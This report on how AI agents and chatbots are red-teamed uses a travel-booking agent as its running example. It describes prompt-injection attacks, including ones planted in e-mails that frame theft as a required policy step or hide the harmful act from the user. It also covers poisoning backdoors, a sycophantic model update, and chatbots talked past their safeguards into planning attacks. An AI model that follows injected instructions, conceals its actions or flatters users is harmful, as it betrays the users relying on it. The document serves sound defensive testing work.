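CAISI's tests, published in January 2025, used AgentDojo, a free set of simulated environments from ETH Zurich that cover office work, travel, banking and the chat service Slack. In each scenario, an agent does a legitimate task for its user and comes across data containing an attacker's instructions. The attack succeeds if the agent carries out the attacker's task. CAISI tested agents running on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was then among the best models at resisting such attacks.

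The strongest attack supplied with AgentDojo succeeded 11% of the time. Red-teamers from CAISI and AISI then developed new attacks for this model on a random selection of the office tasks and tested them on office tasks they had set aside. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three environments, so an attacker may not need to know much about the system an agent works in.

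The model is now two years old, so the 81% is a poor guide to current agents. The difference between the two figures matters more, because the model was the same in both tests and a team that used only the existing attacks would have underestimated the danger by a factor of seven.

CAISI also repeated attacks, using five tasks that an attacker might want done. They ranged from sending a harmless e-mail to stealing the user's largest files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. On average, a single attempt succeeded 57% of the time. When CAISI allowed 25 attempts, the average rose to 80%. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance, at least one of the 25 would almost always succeed, so the attacks must have been much less reliable in some scenarios than in others.

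An average across attacks can therefore mislead. The agent often downloaded and ran a malicious program, which could let an attacker take over the user's computer. It stole files in bulk much less often, but CAISI warns against dismissing that attack, because a single success would do a lot of damage. The travel company should likewise report refunds and leaked passport numbers separately.

### Two public competitions

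In March and April 2025, Gray Swan invited the public to attack agents running on 22 models from companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts in 44 simulated scenarios, competing for $171,800 in prizes, according to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025). More than 62,000 attempts succeeded. Every model eventually failed on every kind of behaviour the organisers targeted.

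Participants could attack through the chat or plant instructions in data that the agent would read, such as a system log. Chat attacks succeeded 5.7% of the time and planted ones 27.1%. The gap was wider for forbidden actions, at 4.2% against 36.8%. These rates are per user session rather than per attempt, which is presumably why they are so much higher than 62,000 in 1.8 million. The comparison wasn't controlled, because participants chose their own methods, and one of the four categories of violation has no figure for planted instructions. But the gap is large enough that a company that tests only its chat window is probably leaving the easier method of attack untested.

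The organisers then selected 4,700 successful attacks and replayed them against 19 models, including some that had not been in the competition. With one try per scenario, the attacks produced violations in 20% to 60% of scenarios, depending on the model. With ten tries, the figure approached 100% for most models.

Dziemian and colleagues report on Gray Swan's next competition, in which the attacker had to make the agent do something harmful and, as a new condition, keep any sign of it out of the agent's final message. A program checked the agent's actions in most scenarios, and a model usually judged whether the message revealed the attack. In three weeks, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 attempts succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios in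 the final results.

These rates understate how often attackers took control, because they leave out attacks that the agent revealed in its message to the user. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and concealed it in roughly half of those. Concealment matters when the user could still have limited the harm. A customer who reads "I've sent your refund to a new account" may be able to call her bank in time, but she can't undo a leak of her passport number even if the agent tells her about it.

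Dziemian and colleagues call their figures an upper bound on vulnerability to attacks that have a single turn to work. Participants could see the conversation so far and knew exactly which action to aim for, and real attackers usually have neither advantage. But the figures are averages over all participants, and a few skilled people had a disproportionate influence on the results. A skilled attacker could well do better than the average, so "upper bound" seems too strong.

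The most useful result for planning a test is that some attacks work on more than one model. Attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded against the other models 44% to 81% of the time. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, which is much less resistant to attack, worked on Opus 4.5. One group of nearly identical attacks, in which the attacker told the agent that it was in a simulation with a control panel, succeeded in 21 scenarios and against nine models.

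A company should therefore look for attacks that have succeeded against strong models. The public release contains only 95 attacks that succeeded against Qwen and failed against every closed model tested. An agent running on a closed model would probably resist all 95, so its owner would learn almost nothing. The organisers offer to run the full set on request.

The competition also gives buyers a reason to compare models before choosing one. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that attack success rates differed sharply between models, and that more capable models weren't consistently more resistant. Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak correlation between a model's score on hard science questions and its resistance to attack, and that correlation could easily have been due to chance.

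### Defences against attackers who adapt

A company that finds its agent vulnerable will probably look for a published defence, many of which have impressive test results. *The Attacker Moves Second* retested 12 defences against prompt injection or jailbreaks. Most of the original tests had reported attack success rates near zero, usually because the researchers had reused old attacks or run an automated attack that nobody had adapted to the defence.

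The new attackers knew which defence they faced, or could learn from how it responded. In the automated attacks, a program proposed inputs, scored how close each came to succeeding, and used the best to produce better ones. More than 500 people also took part in a contest. Here are some of the results for prompt injection.

| Type of defence | How it should work | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
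|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions | Marks which text to trust, or repeats the user's request after the untrusted material | Above 95%, compared with as little as 1% for old attacks |
| Training on known attacks | Teaches the model to ignore injected instructions | 96% for one defence, compared with 2% for old attacks |
| Filter | A separate model looks for injections and blocks them | Above 90% for three filters, 71% for a fourth |
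| Hidden check | Runs the agent again with a different request and looks for the same suspicious actions | 76%, or 95% when the attacker knew how the check worked |

Many of the successful attacks contained nothing obviously malicious. Some presented the harmful action as a routine step that company policy required before the agent could finish the user's task. A filter strict enough to stop these would also block many genuine e-mails, since real companies send messages about required steps.

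The results don't show how much such an attack would cost a criminal. The researchers deliberately gave their attackers plenty of computing power, and the automated attack on the filters had access to each filter's confidence scores, which an outsider usually can't see. *The Attacker Moves Second* accepts that filters are worth having against unsophisticated attackers. But a near-zero success rate for old attacks is no evidence that a defence will stop a determined attacker.

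The travel company would therefore tell its testers exactly how the defences work and give them time to revise their e-mails after each failure. The contest also gives it a reason to have people try the refund attack, as well as a program. On a selected set of scenarios and defences, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human contestants, taken together, succeeded every time.

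### What system cards reported in 2026

Developers have made considerable progress since those tests. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 gives unusually detailed results. The table shows its figures for the model with extended reasoning on.

| Test | Attempts allowed | Without extra safeguards | With extra safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks from a Gray Swan competition, 28 scenarios | 1 | 0.2% chance of success | Not given |
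| The same attacks | 15 | 2.0% chance of success | Not given |
| Coding, 40 scenarios | 200 per scenario | Success in 13 scenarios (0.56% of attempts) | 4 scenarios (0.18%) |
| Operating a computer through its screen, 14 scenarios | 200 per scenario | 1 scenario (0.54%) | 1 scenario (0.25%) |
| Web browsing, 129 scenarios | 10 per scenario | 11 scenarios (3.70%) | None |

On the Gray Swan attacks, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a failure rate of 3.1% after one attempt and 20.0% after 15. Meta's Muse Spark, the best of the models from other companies, had a rate of 16.5% after 15. Anthropic ran the comparison itself, but tested its own models without additional safeguards, while the other companies' models may have had some.

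Readers need to know the number of attempts to interpret any of these figures. In the coding test, "0.56% of attempts" and "a third of scenarios" describe the same result. The first is closer to the risk from an attacker who gets one chance, and the second to the risk from an attacker who can keep trying unnoticed. When Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, operated a computer through its screen, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate after 200 attempts was 78.6%, according to VentureBeat.

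Results for one kind of work may not carry over to another. Anthropic's Mythos 5 did almost as well as Opus 5 on the Gray Swan attacks, with an attack success rate of 2.6% after 15 attempts. But in the browser, without safeguards, attackers succeeded against it in 29.7% of attempts. The smaller Sonnet 5 did worse than Mythos 5 on the Gray Swan attacks but far better in the browser, where the attack success rate was 0.93%. If the travel agent reads both e-mail and web pages, the company needs to test it on both.

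Some of these tests are also less demanding than they look. The Gray Swan attacks are a fixed collection, and Anthropic warns that fixed collections can give a false sense of security. Anthropic had just stopped using the collection from the 2025 competition because its models had been at or near the best possible score for several releases. In the coding test, the automated attacker had practised on earlier models, not Opus 5. Anthropic was still setting up a bounty programme in which people would attack Opus 5 directly, so the card has no results from that programme.

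Other developers have published less. VentureBeat compared documents from the first half of 2026 and found that OpenAI had tested GPT-5.5 only with known attacks, on one type of connection to outside data, and had given a single score. Google had published no prompt-injection results for its Gemini 3 models. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), OpenAI later added results to the GPT-5.6 system card. Failure rates were low for attacks through the chat and higher for attacks through tools and outside content, as in the 2025 competition.

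### Tampering with the training data

An attacker can also act before the travel company rents its model, by planting documents where a developer is likely to collect training data. Training on these documents can give the model a *backdoor*, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as an unusual phrase. Ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal the backdoor because the testers don't know the trigger.

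In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that about 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor at every model size they tried. This undermines the assumption that an attacker must control a certain share of the training data, which would make models trained on enormous collections safer from small attacks. The backdoor only made the models produce gibberish, and the models were much smaller than today's leading ones, so the experiment doesn't show that 250 documents could make a commercial agent steal from its users.

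Researchers also keep breaking published defences against backdoors and poisoned data, according to *The Attacker Moves Second*.

The travel company can't inspect the data behind a rented model, though it can ask the developer how it screens documents. It has more control over any further training it does itself. If it trains the model on past customer chats, its customers write part of the training data. Testers could add a harmless trigger to a copy of those chats, train a test version, and see whether the company's checks catch the planted text and whether the trigger works. They should vary the number of planted chats to find how few an attacker needs, which a percentage alone might not show.

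### Ordinary flaws around the model

Some attacks on AI products exploit the surrounding software and don't involve fooling a model. In the video-processing case from Bullwinkel and colleagues, the outdated component was FFmpeg, a widely used program for handling video. The testers found it by scanning the services behind the application, then uploaded a file that made the server send requests on their behalf.

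Microsoft updated FFmpeg, which removed the known flaw, and moved the program into an isolated environment with no network access. The isolation also limits the damage from flaws that nobody has found yet.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also cite research on GPT-4 and Microsoft Copilot in which an eavesdropper could work out much of the wording of encrypted replies. The encrypted traffic revealed the length of each token, the small piece of text that a model produces at each step. Better training could not have prevented this, because the leak was in how the service sent its data.

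The travel agent's map should therefore include the software that handles material before the model reads it. If the agent opens tickets that arrive as PDF files, a stranger can send a file designed to attack the PDF reader. Testers should also check for outdated components, passwords left in the program's code, and error messages that reveal too much. A conventional security tester can do most of this and may find a way into the customer database that doesn't require prompt injection.

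### Better training or tighter permissions

People who work on prompt injection disagree about how far better models can solve it. Optimists can point to rapid recent improvement: without safeguards, Opus 4.8 failed in 31.5% of browser attempts and Opus 5 in 3.70%. Boris Cherny of Anthropic, quoted in Willison (2026), called Opus 5 "very hard to prompt inject successfully". The Decoder went further with the headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, though its article also mentions OpenAI's admission the previous December that the problem may never be fully solved.

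Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, accepts the improvement but maintains that preventing prompt injection in general is impossible. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that training and input checks can reduce the risk but not eliminate it. Because some attacks worked across many models, Dziemian and colleagues conclude that developers need to limit what agents can do and keep untrusted text from steering them.

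The browser result is weaker support for the optimists than it appears. Attackers failed in all 129 scenarios only when Anthropic switched on its *auto mode*, which inspects incoming material for injections and uses a second model to block dangerous actions. Without it, they succeeded in 11 of them. The result therefore supports combining several defences, but it doesn't show that training alone is enough. Like the filters in *The Attacker Moves Second*, auto mode's checks have to recognise an attack to stop it, so a patient attacker may find one they miss.

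A limit on the agent's permissions doesn't depend on recognising the attack. If the booking system can send refunds only to the card that paid, no e-mail can redirect one. Suppose a scammer sends the same message to 100,000 customers and the attack works 0.2% of the time. Without the restriction, the scammer would steal 200 refunds, worth £60,000 at £300 each, even though a 0.2% failure rate looks excellent in a system card.

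More elaborate versions of this idea track where information came from. Microsoft's FIDES system uses *information flow control* to block indirect prompt injection with fixed rules, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. In the travel agent, such a system could label everything from a stranger's e-mail as untrusted, keep the label on anything the agent derived from it, and prevent labelled information from determining who gets paid.

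Restricting an agent's permissions also makes it less useful, however. An agent that can't act on anything in an e-mail can't rebook a customer when the airline writes to cancel her flight. The company could require her approval for each booking, but people get used to pressing "yes", and a hijacked agent may describe the booking misleadingly. Ordinary software should therefore write the approval request from the actual transaction, showing the price, date and recipient and omitting the agent's description.

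Sensible limits on permissions can't prevent every harm. An e-mail assistant must be able to mark messages as read and decide what to leave out of a summary, and the attacker needed only those abilities to hide the contract deadline. Preventing that attack requires a model that doesn't follow the injected instruction or a filter that catches it.

For payments, deletions and the release of private data, the company should therefore rely on permissions and assume that the model will sometimes fail. Better models matter most for the everyday judgements that the agent has to be free to make. Organisations already combine the two approaches, according to a January 2026 notice in the Federal Register (2026), which lists both limiting an agent to the access it needs and training models to rank instructions by their source.

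Testers can check the model's permissions without first finding a prompt injection that works. They replace the model with a simple program that requests the most harmful action available at every step, such as a refund to a stranger's account, and record which requests the rest of the system carries out. The requests that go through show which harms the system relies on the model alone to prevent.

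## Testing for harm in normal use

Limits on the travel agent's permissions protect customers from thieves, but not from the company's policy of mentioning cash only to customers who ask about it. When a customer accepts a voucher because of that policy, nobody has attacked the system, the company means no harm, and the agent has worked as designed.

In normal use, an agent might harm people by agreeing with them too readily, which researchers call *sycophancy*. If a customer says after a bad week at work that she will spend her savings on a trip round the world, a sycophantic agent calls the idea brave and looks for flights. The agent might also miss signs that someone is in danger, for instance by replying with a list of departure times when a customer booking a flight to his father's funeral mentions that he sees no reason to go on. A customer who chats with the agent every night might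 gradually stop phoning her friends. The agent might also serve some groups worse than others, for instance by mentioning cash less often to people who write poor English.

People can also trust a system too much. If the agent has given a customer correct visa advice 49 times, she probably won't check the fiftieth answer. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, by Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, describes the case of Jake Moffatt, who booked flights with Air Canada in November 2022 after his grandmother died. The airline's chatbot wrongly suggested that he could apply for the cheaper bereavement fare afterwards. A Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable and remarked that the airline hadn't explained why customers should check one part of its website against another. The wrong answer was an unprovoked failure, but it cost Moffatt money because he relied on the chatbot, as most customers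 would.

### Why attack-minded testers miss these harms

A tester who thinks like an attacker looks for a reply that breaks a rule, but normal use may cause harm without one. For example, a customer might chat with an AI system every night for six weeks and receive only friendly, accurate replies. A judge who read any one of her conversations would pass it, because the harm to her develops over the whole six weeks.

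NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes a 29-year-old woman who confided in a ChatGPT "therapist" for months before she died by suicide in February 2025. The exchange runs to nearly 1,800 pages. Her parents and her closest friend didn't know how bad things were, and her human therapist didn't know she was suicidal. One case can't show what part a chatbot played in a death, but testers would want to know whether anything in those months made her more likely to tell another person. They couldn't find that out by scoring one reply at a time.

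Testers may also differ from the people at risk. For *Organization Matters* (2025), Ren, Cheon and Li interviewed 17 people in China who do red-teaming or work closely with it. They found that subtle risks to vulnerable users went unnoticed until after release, and that red teams lacked user-centred methods. More than half of the interviewees had less than a year's experience, their average age was 26, and only two were women. A team like this would struggle to imitate a bereaved pensioner, for example. The researchers found some interviewees through other participants, so the sample may not represent the field.

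### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through the company's tests.

During part of its training, a model writes replies to prompts, and a set of *reward signals* scores them. Training then makes high-scoring kinds of reply more likely. The update combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

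Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer agreeable replies, so training on their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings probably made the model more agreeable. Memory made the problem worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so generally.

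OpenAI's offline evaluations, which are sets of test questions it runs before releasing a model, generally showed no problem. It also ran an *A/B test*, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their clicks, preferences and usage with those of other users. The users who had the new version seemed to like it.

Some of the expert testers, who talk to each new model, said this one's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and didn't explicitly report sycophancy. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but the release process had no test for it. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users.

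OpenAI therefore had to choose between favourable numbers and a few experts' unease. It released the update because the users who had tried it responded well, and later said that releasing it was the wrong decision.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

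The A/B test was badly suited to catching this fault because the company judged the model by users' approval, which had also helped to train it. A flattered user who clicks thumbs-up contributes to both the training and the test result. OpenAI's first explanation, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that it had focused on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

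Afterwards, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat personality, reliability, deception and hallucination as possible reasons to block a launch, even when A/B results look good. It also planned to let volunteers try some versions early, give hands-on testing more weight, improve its offline and A/B tests, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations. By the release of GPT-5.1, OpenAI had added mental health and emotional reliance to its standard pre-release tests.

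A company can't cancel every release that an expert has a bad feeling about, but it can test for the suspected problem. Suppose a tester thinks the new version of an AI travel agent is too enthusiastic. The team could write 50 unwise travel plans and present each one twice to both the old and new versions, once as the customer's own idea and once as a friend's. If the new version praises the plans as the customer's but criticises them as a friend's, and the old version doesn't, the team has more definite evidence to act on.

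### What a small percentage means

People in crisis make up a small share of a chatbot's users. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that share, and NPR was still using one of its figures in August 2026. The last column shows the estimates scaled to a service with 1.2 billion weekly users.

| Sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week, out of 1.2 billion |
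|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 840,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05%, including implicit signs of suicidal thoughts | 1.8 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.8 million |

The rows shouldn't be added together, because one person can show more than one sign. Multiplying them by 52 wouldn't give a yearly total either, because many of the same people may appear week after week. NPR assumed 900 million users and got 1.35 million for the second row.

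The estimates are also sensitive to small errors in detection. Suppose a detector finds 90% of the 1.8 million people in the second row and wrongly flags 0.2% of everyone else. It flags 1.62 million people correctly and about 2.4 million wrongly, so most of the people it flags aren't at risk. Halving the rate of false alarms to 0.1% would cut the number flagged by about 1.2 million without any change in the users. OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can greatly affect its figures, which may change materially.

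Even so, a low failure rate could affect many people. If the chatbot responded badly to 1% of those 1.8 million, that would be 18,000 people a week. A random sample of 1,000 users would include only one or two with explicit signs of suicidal intent, so testers have to create such conversations themselves.

### Simulated users with a history and a mood

Trying an untested chatbot on real patients is ethically risky, as *PAIR-SAFE* (2026) points out. Researchers also have few suitable records of real conversations, so they often have a second model play the person in distress, much as Petri's auditor plays a customer when testers look for unprovoked failures.

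In *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support* (2026), testers start by giving each simulated patient a background, a clinical condition, personal circumstances and an initial state of mind, drawn from research on people with alcohol problems. After each reply from the chatbot, the simulator works out how the patient would react to it and updates the patient's state of mind, for example by raising hopelessness from 4 to 5. It then writes the patient's next message to match that state.

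Testers also need a range of simulated users. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) creates 30 by combining five psychiatric vulnerabilities with six things a user might be seeking from the conversation, and has them talk to nine chatbots. The simulated users are not allowed to ask directly for step-by-step instructions for self-harm, violence or crime, which keeps the test from turning into a search for jailbreaks. Automated judges score each turn as well as the whole conversation, so researchers can see where a supportive exchange starts to go wrong.

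Models are not good at playing people in distress by default. In early versions of *VERA-MH* (2026), the simulated users wrote several grammatical paragraphs at a time, put their moods between asterisks and thanked the chatbot profusely. When told to leave once they felt the conversation had nothing more to offer them, many ended it in apparent frustration. *PAIR-SAFE* checks realism by comparing a simulated reply with what the real client said next in a counselling session. It also compares real replies with ones simulated for a different client. If both comparisons were equally close, the simulator would be producing a generic patient.

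The simulator in *SimAI* (2026) contains a map of the patient's thoughts, emotions, behaviour and physical sensations, and different parts of the map become active as the conversation proceeds. Thirty mental-health professionals and trainees tested its realism by interviewing the simulated patients. On average, they rated SimAI higher than the rival simulators for authenticity, realistic help-seeking and usefulness in training clinicians. When the researchers used SimAI to test AI systems, they found safety failures in long conversations with vulnerable users.

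There were only thirty raters, and some were still in training. They judged whether the patient seemed real, not whether a chatbot would affect a real patient in the same way. The rise in hopelessness from 4 to 5 is only one model's prediction for a simulated patient. A tester can use it to find replies that a clinician should read, but not to estimate how many people the chatbot would harm.

Tests with simulated users can also miss dependence if every conversation starts afresh, as in VERA-MH. The travel company could simulate a 71-year-old widower who is rebooking a trip he had planned with his wife. He would return for 30 sessions, and both he and the agent would remember the earlier ones. Testers would check whether the agent encourages him to travel with his daughter or presents itself as all the company he needs.

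### Clinicians as authors and judges

According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, Microsoft's red team tested a chatbot by playing users in distress, then began developing guidelines for such tests with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine. The guidelines describe each scenario, give examples of acceptable and risky behaviour, and list the possible harms to the user by severity.

A company could use the same structure with clinicians, some of whom would write the scenarios and decide in advance what a good response would include. At least two other clinicians would then read each conversation in full and score it independently, without knowing which model produced it. They need the full conversation because a reply that would be kind early on may be negligent after the user has twice hinted at a plan.

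OpenAI ran a large scoring exercise of this sort in 2025. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 responses to serious mental-health situations and compared a new version of GPT-5 with GPT-4o. OpenAI also used automated tests to compare the new version with the August version of GPT-5.

| Subject | Sample for the clinicians' comparison | Fall in undesired responses since GPT-4o, according to clinicians | Automated score for acceptable behaviour, August version to new version |
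|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 677 | 39% | 27% to 92% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 630 | 52% | 77% to 91% |
| Emotional reliance | 507 | 42% | 50% to 97% |

The clinicians found a real improvement, but OpenAI doesn't give the starting rate. A fall of 39% could mean a drop from 50% of responses to about 30%, or from 10% to about 6%. The automated tests showed larger falls in unacceptable responses, of 89%, 61% and 94%. These results don't contradict the clinicians' findings, because the two sets have different starting points and may use different conversations. But a reader who saw only the automated scores might think the problem was nearly solved.

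The clinicians agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time about whether a response was desirable. Two people answering by coin toss would agree half the time, so this is only moderate agreement, though some of the disagreement reflects real differences of professional opinion. The study is also limited because OpenAI tested its own models against its own definitions of good behaviour, on cases it had chosen for their difficulty. The clinicians judged only the responses, not their effects on the people who might receive them.

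In some tests, OpenAI gives a new model a very long conversation in which an older model has already behaved badly, and checks how the new model continues it. A model that would answer well at the start of a conversation may continue bad behavior that is already there.

Models can handle harms that arise in normal use less well than more familiar harms. OpenAI tested its voice model GPT-Live-1 on difficult artificial prompts in eight areas. The model's two lowest scores were 0.84 for mental health and 0.91 for emotional reliance, compared with 1.00 for hate and 0.98 for self-harm. It scored higher than the older voice model in all eight areas.

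### Prompts that differ only in the person

To find unequal treatment, testers write two requests that are identical except for a sign of the person's group, such as a name, an age or a pronoun. They run each version many times and compare the answers to the same version to see how much they vary by chance. The judge should see the answers without names and score something definite, such as the price offered or whether the agent mentioned cash.

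Suppose the travel company's voucher test, with its 200 pairs of fluent and less fluent customers, gives these results.

| | Less fluent customer hears about cash | Less fluent customer doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Fluent customer hears about cash | 120 pairs | 32 pairs |
| Fluent customer doesn't | 8 pairs | 40 pairs |

The agent told 76% of the fluent customers about cash and 64% of the others. The evidence of unequal treatment comes from the 40 pairs in which the agent told only one customer. In 32 of those pairs, it told the fluent one. If fluency made no difference, either customer would be equally likely to be the one told, and a split at least this uneven would happen less than once in 1,000 tries.

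The company still has to work out what the agent was responding to. Poor English can make a request less clear, and a first name can suggest age and class as well as ethnicity. Some differences are desirable, such as asking a wheelchair user about help with boarding, so testers need to decide beforehand which differences would be unfair.

Microsoft used a related method to test an image generator, with prompts about secretaries and bosses that didn't mention gender. Bullwinkel and colleagues show four of the pictures but give no counts, so readers can't tell how uneven the results were. Readers would also need to know whether to compare the results with an even split between men and women or with the actual proportion of women among secretaries.

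These tests need to include prompts for which varying the race or gender of the people shown would be wrong. Developers sometimes add words such as "female" or "Black" to a user's request for a picture of a doctor. Singh and colleagues link this approach to the controversy over Google's Gemini, which produced pictures of Nazi-era German soldiers of different races.

### Following real users

Only a study of real people can show whether using a chatbot for months makes them lonelier. In a trial, researchers ask volunteers about their loneliness, sleep and time with friends, then randomly assign them to different versions of the system. They ask the same questions again after several weeks and at the end. They should also follow up with people who stop using the system, because those who had a bad experience may be the first to leave. They need a clinician who can intervene if someone is in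 danger. Researchers cannot ethically give people a version they expect to be harmful, but they can compare the current version with one they hope is safer.

An A/B test already assigns users at random. OpenAI's test in April 2025 lacked a measure of whether the new model was good for people, and it may also have been too short for harm to appear.

Figures without a comparison group are hard to interpret. OpenAI says that when teenagers were shown a reminder to take a break, they took one or left within five minutes in nearly half of the conversations (Geo News, *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day*, 2026). Many of them might have been about to stop anyway, which the company could test by withholding the reminder from a random group. Teenagers' average use of under 15 minutes a day can also hide much heavier use by a few. Fewer than 2% of teenagers use ChatGPT for more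 than three hours at a stretch, but they may be most at risk.

Testers can imitate long-term use without recruiting vulnerable people. In October 2026 the non-profit Common Sense Media reported on more than a dozen accounts it had created to test ChatGPT for Teens. It called the product an unacceptable risk and found failures in five main areas (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). When testers discussed suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, the system often alerted parents late or not at all, and it did not reliably suggest a crisis line or professional help.

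OpenAI objected that linking a parent's account to a teenager's can take hours, so much of the testing may have happened before the alerts were active. Common Sense Media replied that some accounts had been linked for long enough and still produced no timely alert. Geo News reports that notifications arrived only for accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. If so, a one-day test would have found no alerts, and a test lasting weeks might have found them without revealing how late they came. Testers should record when they linked each account and vary how long they wait.

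Over-reliance is easier to study in a laboratory, where mistakes do no damage. The travel company could ask volunteers to plan invented trips with an agent that gives wrong visa advice one time in ten, and count how many errors they catch. It could then test whether a link to the official visa page helps them catch more errors than a general warning that the agent makes mistakes.

### What members of the public add

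Company testers may not recognise every harm that matters to a system's users. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* argues that in-house teams are often too uniform and favour the developer's categories of harm over the ones users would name. It describes three public exercises from late 2024, all involving the non-profit Humane Intelligence.

The first exercise, with the US standards agency NIST, was open to any adult living in the United States and enrolled 457 people. Participants tried to make a meal planner give harmful advice, a travel adviser make factual errors or propose nonsensical trips, and a film guide reveal spoilers. The 30 highest scorers were eligible for the second exercise, held over three days at a security conference, where two teams tested products from four owners and judged whether a standard list of AI risks was useful. The third exercise, with a Singapore government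 agency, looked for cultural and linguistic bias across nine countries and languages and produced data for new benchmarks.

The Singapore exercise comes closest to testing normal use, because people who know a culture can recognise an insult or a stereotype that a translated test would miss. In the first exercise, participants tried to produce as many violations as possible, so they were still acting as attackers. Choosing the highest scorers for the second also favours people who are good at producing violations. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* reports that those chosen still came from varied backgrounds, but it gives few findings from any of the exercises, so its case for public red-teaming rests mainly on how the exercises were designed.

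Singh and colleagues interviewed 26 people and observed three public events. One organiser wanted to recruit students from community colleges because each has its own unusual local problems and data. Another interviewee said that telling workers which outputs count as harmful erases their own values, which defeats the purpose of recruiting varied people. A third liked giving testers a list of harms but noticed that testers then tended to find only what was on it. Organisers could get some of the benefits of both approaches by letting testers explore freely before giving them the list.

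The main objection to these events is that participants work for free and have no power over the result. A student who took part in an exercise at DEF CON valued the chance to change who has influence over AI, but worried that companies were "just harvesting data". Singh and colleagues share part of this worry. The public usually gets to judge a system only after a company has built it, and the exercise turns people's concerns into labelled data for training. Even hired testers seldom hear what the developer did with their findings.

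Defenders can reply that participants learn how these systems fail, and several told Singh and colleagues that they valued this. But a company could teach people the same things without keeping their prompts. A specialist in AI risk gave a stronger reply, that most people only want protection and don't want to be involved in the details of design. That may be true of decisions about how a model works, but customers who lose money because they have to ask for their cash have a good claim to help decide whether they should have to ask.

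The travel company can address much of the objection by paying participants, asking them beforehand what they would consider unfair, and telling them what it changed. It could also give them some power by promising before the test to drop the voucher policy if more than an agreed share of them miss out on cash. If it won't promise that, it should tell them so before they sign up.

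## From a striking output to an established result

In November 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which carries out investigations for Congress, released the results of a covert red-team test. That spring its investigators had posed as ordinary users of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok and asked for help with planning attacks on American targets. All four chatbots gave it. The result is alarming, but it doesn't show how often chatbots would give such help, which users would get it, or whether it would make a difference to what those users could do.

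### Four chatbots and four attack plans

GAO chose two scenarios, a bombing meant to kill many people and an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. It randomly assigned two chatbots to each, so each chatbot faced only one scenario, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026). GAO hasn't revealed which chatbot produced which plan, or the prompts its investigators used.

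The summary of GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* says that the prompts triggered safeguards on every platform, such as refusals and deleted information. The investigators got past the safeguards with common techniques, and each chatbot produced a plan in less than 12 hours. Some safeguards acted too late. Both chatbots in the grid scenario deleted information they had already given, according to Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*. One company suspended an investigator's account only after the test was over, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026).

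GAO checked the plans by doing its own research, visiting sites and consulting experts. Kevin Walsh, who directs its IT and cybersecurity audits, said a bomb squad commander had looked at the explosives instructions and confirmed that they would work (Cybernews, *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours*, 2026). For safety, the investigators modified some checks and left some instructions untested.

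GAO judged the plans "largely viable", but they contained mistakes. One map put roads in the wrong place, and one plan didn't account for high walls around its target, according to CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack* (2026). Another plan was set for a date when the expected event wasn't taking place. Walsh told Cybernews that the bomb plans were free of hallucinations. However, Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026) indicates that both bomb plans gave an exact date, and only two of the four plans did, so the wrong date seems to come from one of them. Perhaps Walsh meant only the instructions for the explosives, and even experts need to define what they are judging.

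### The companies' objections

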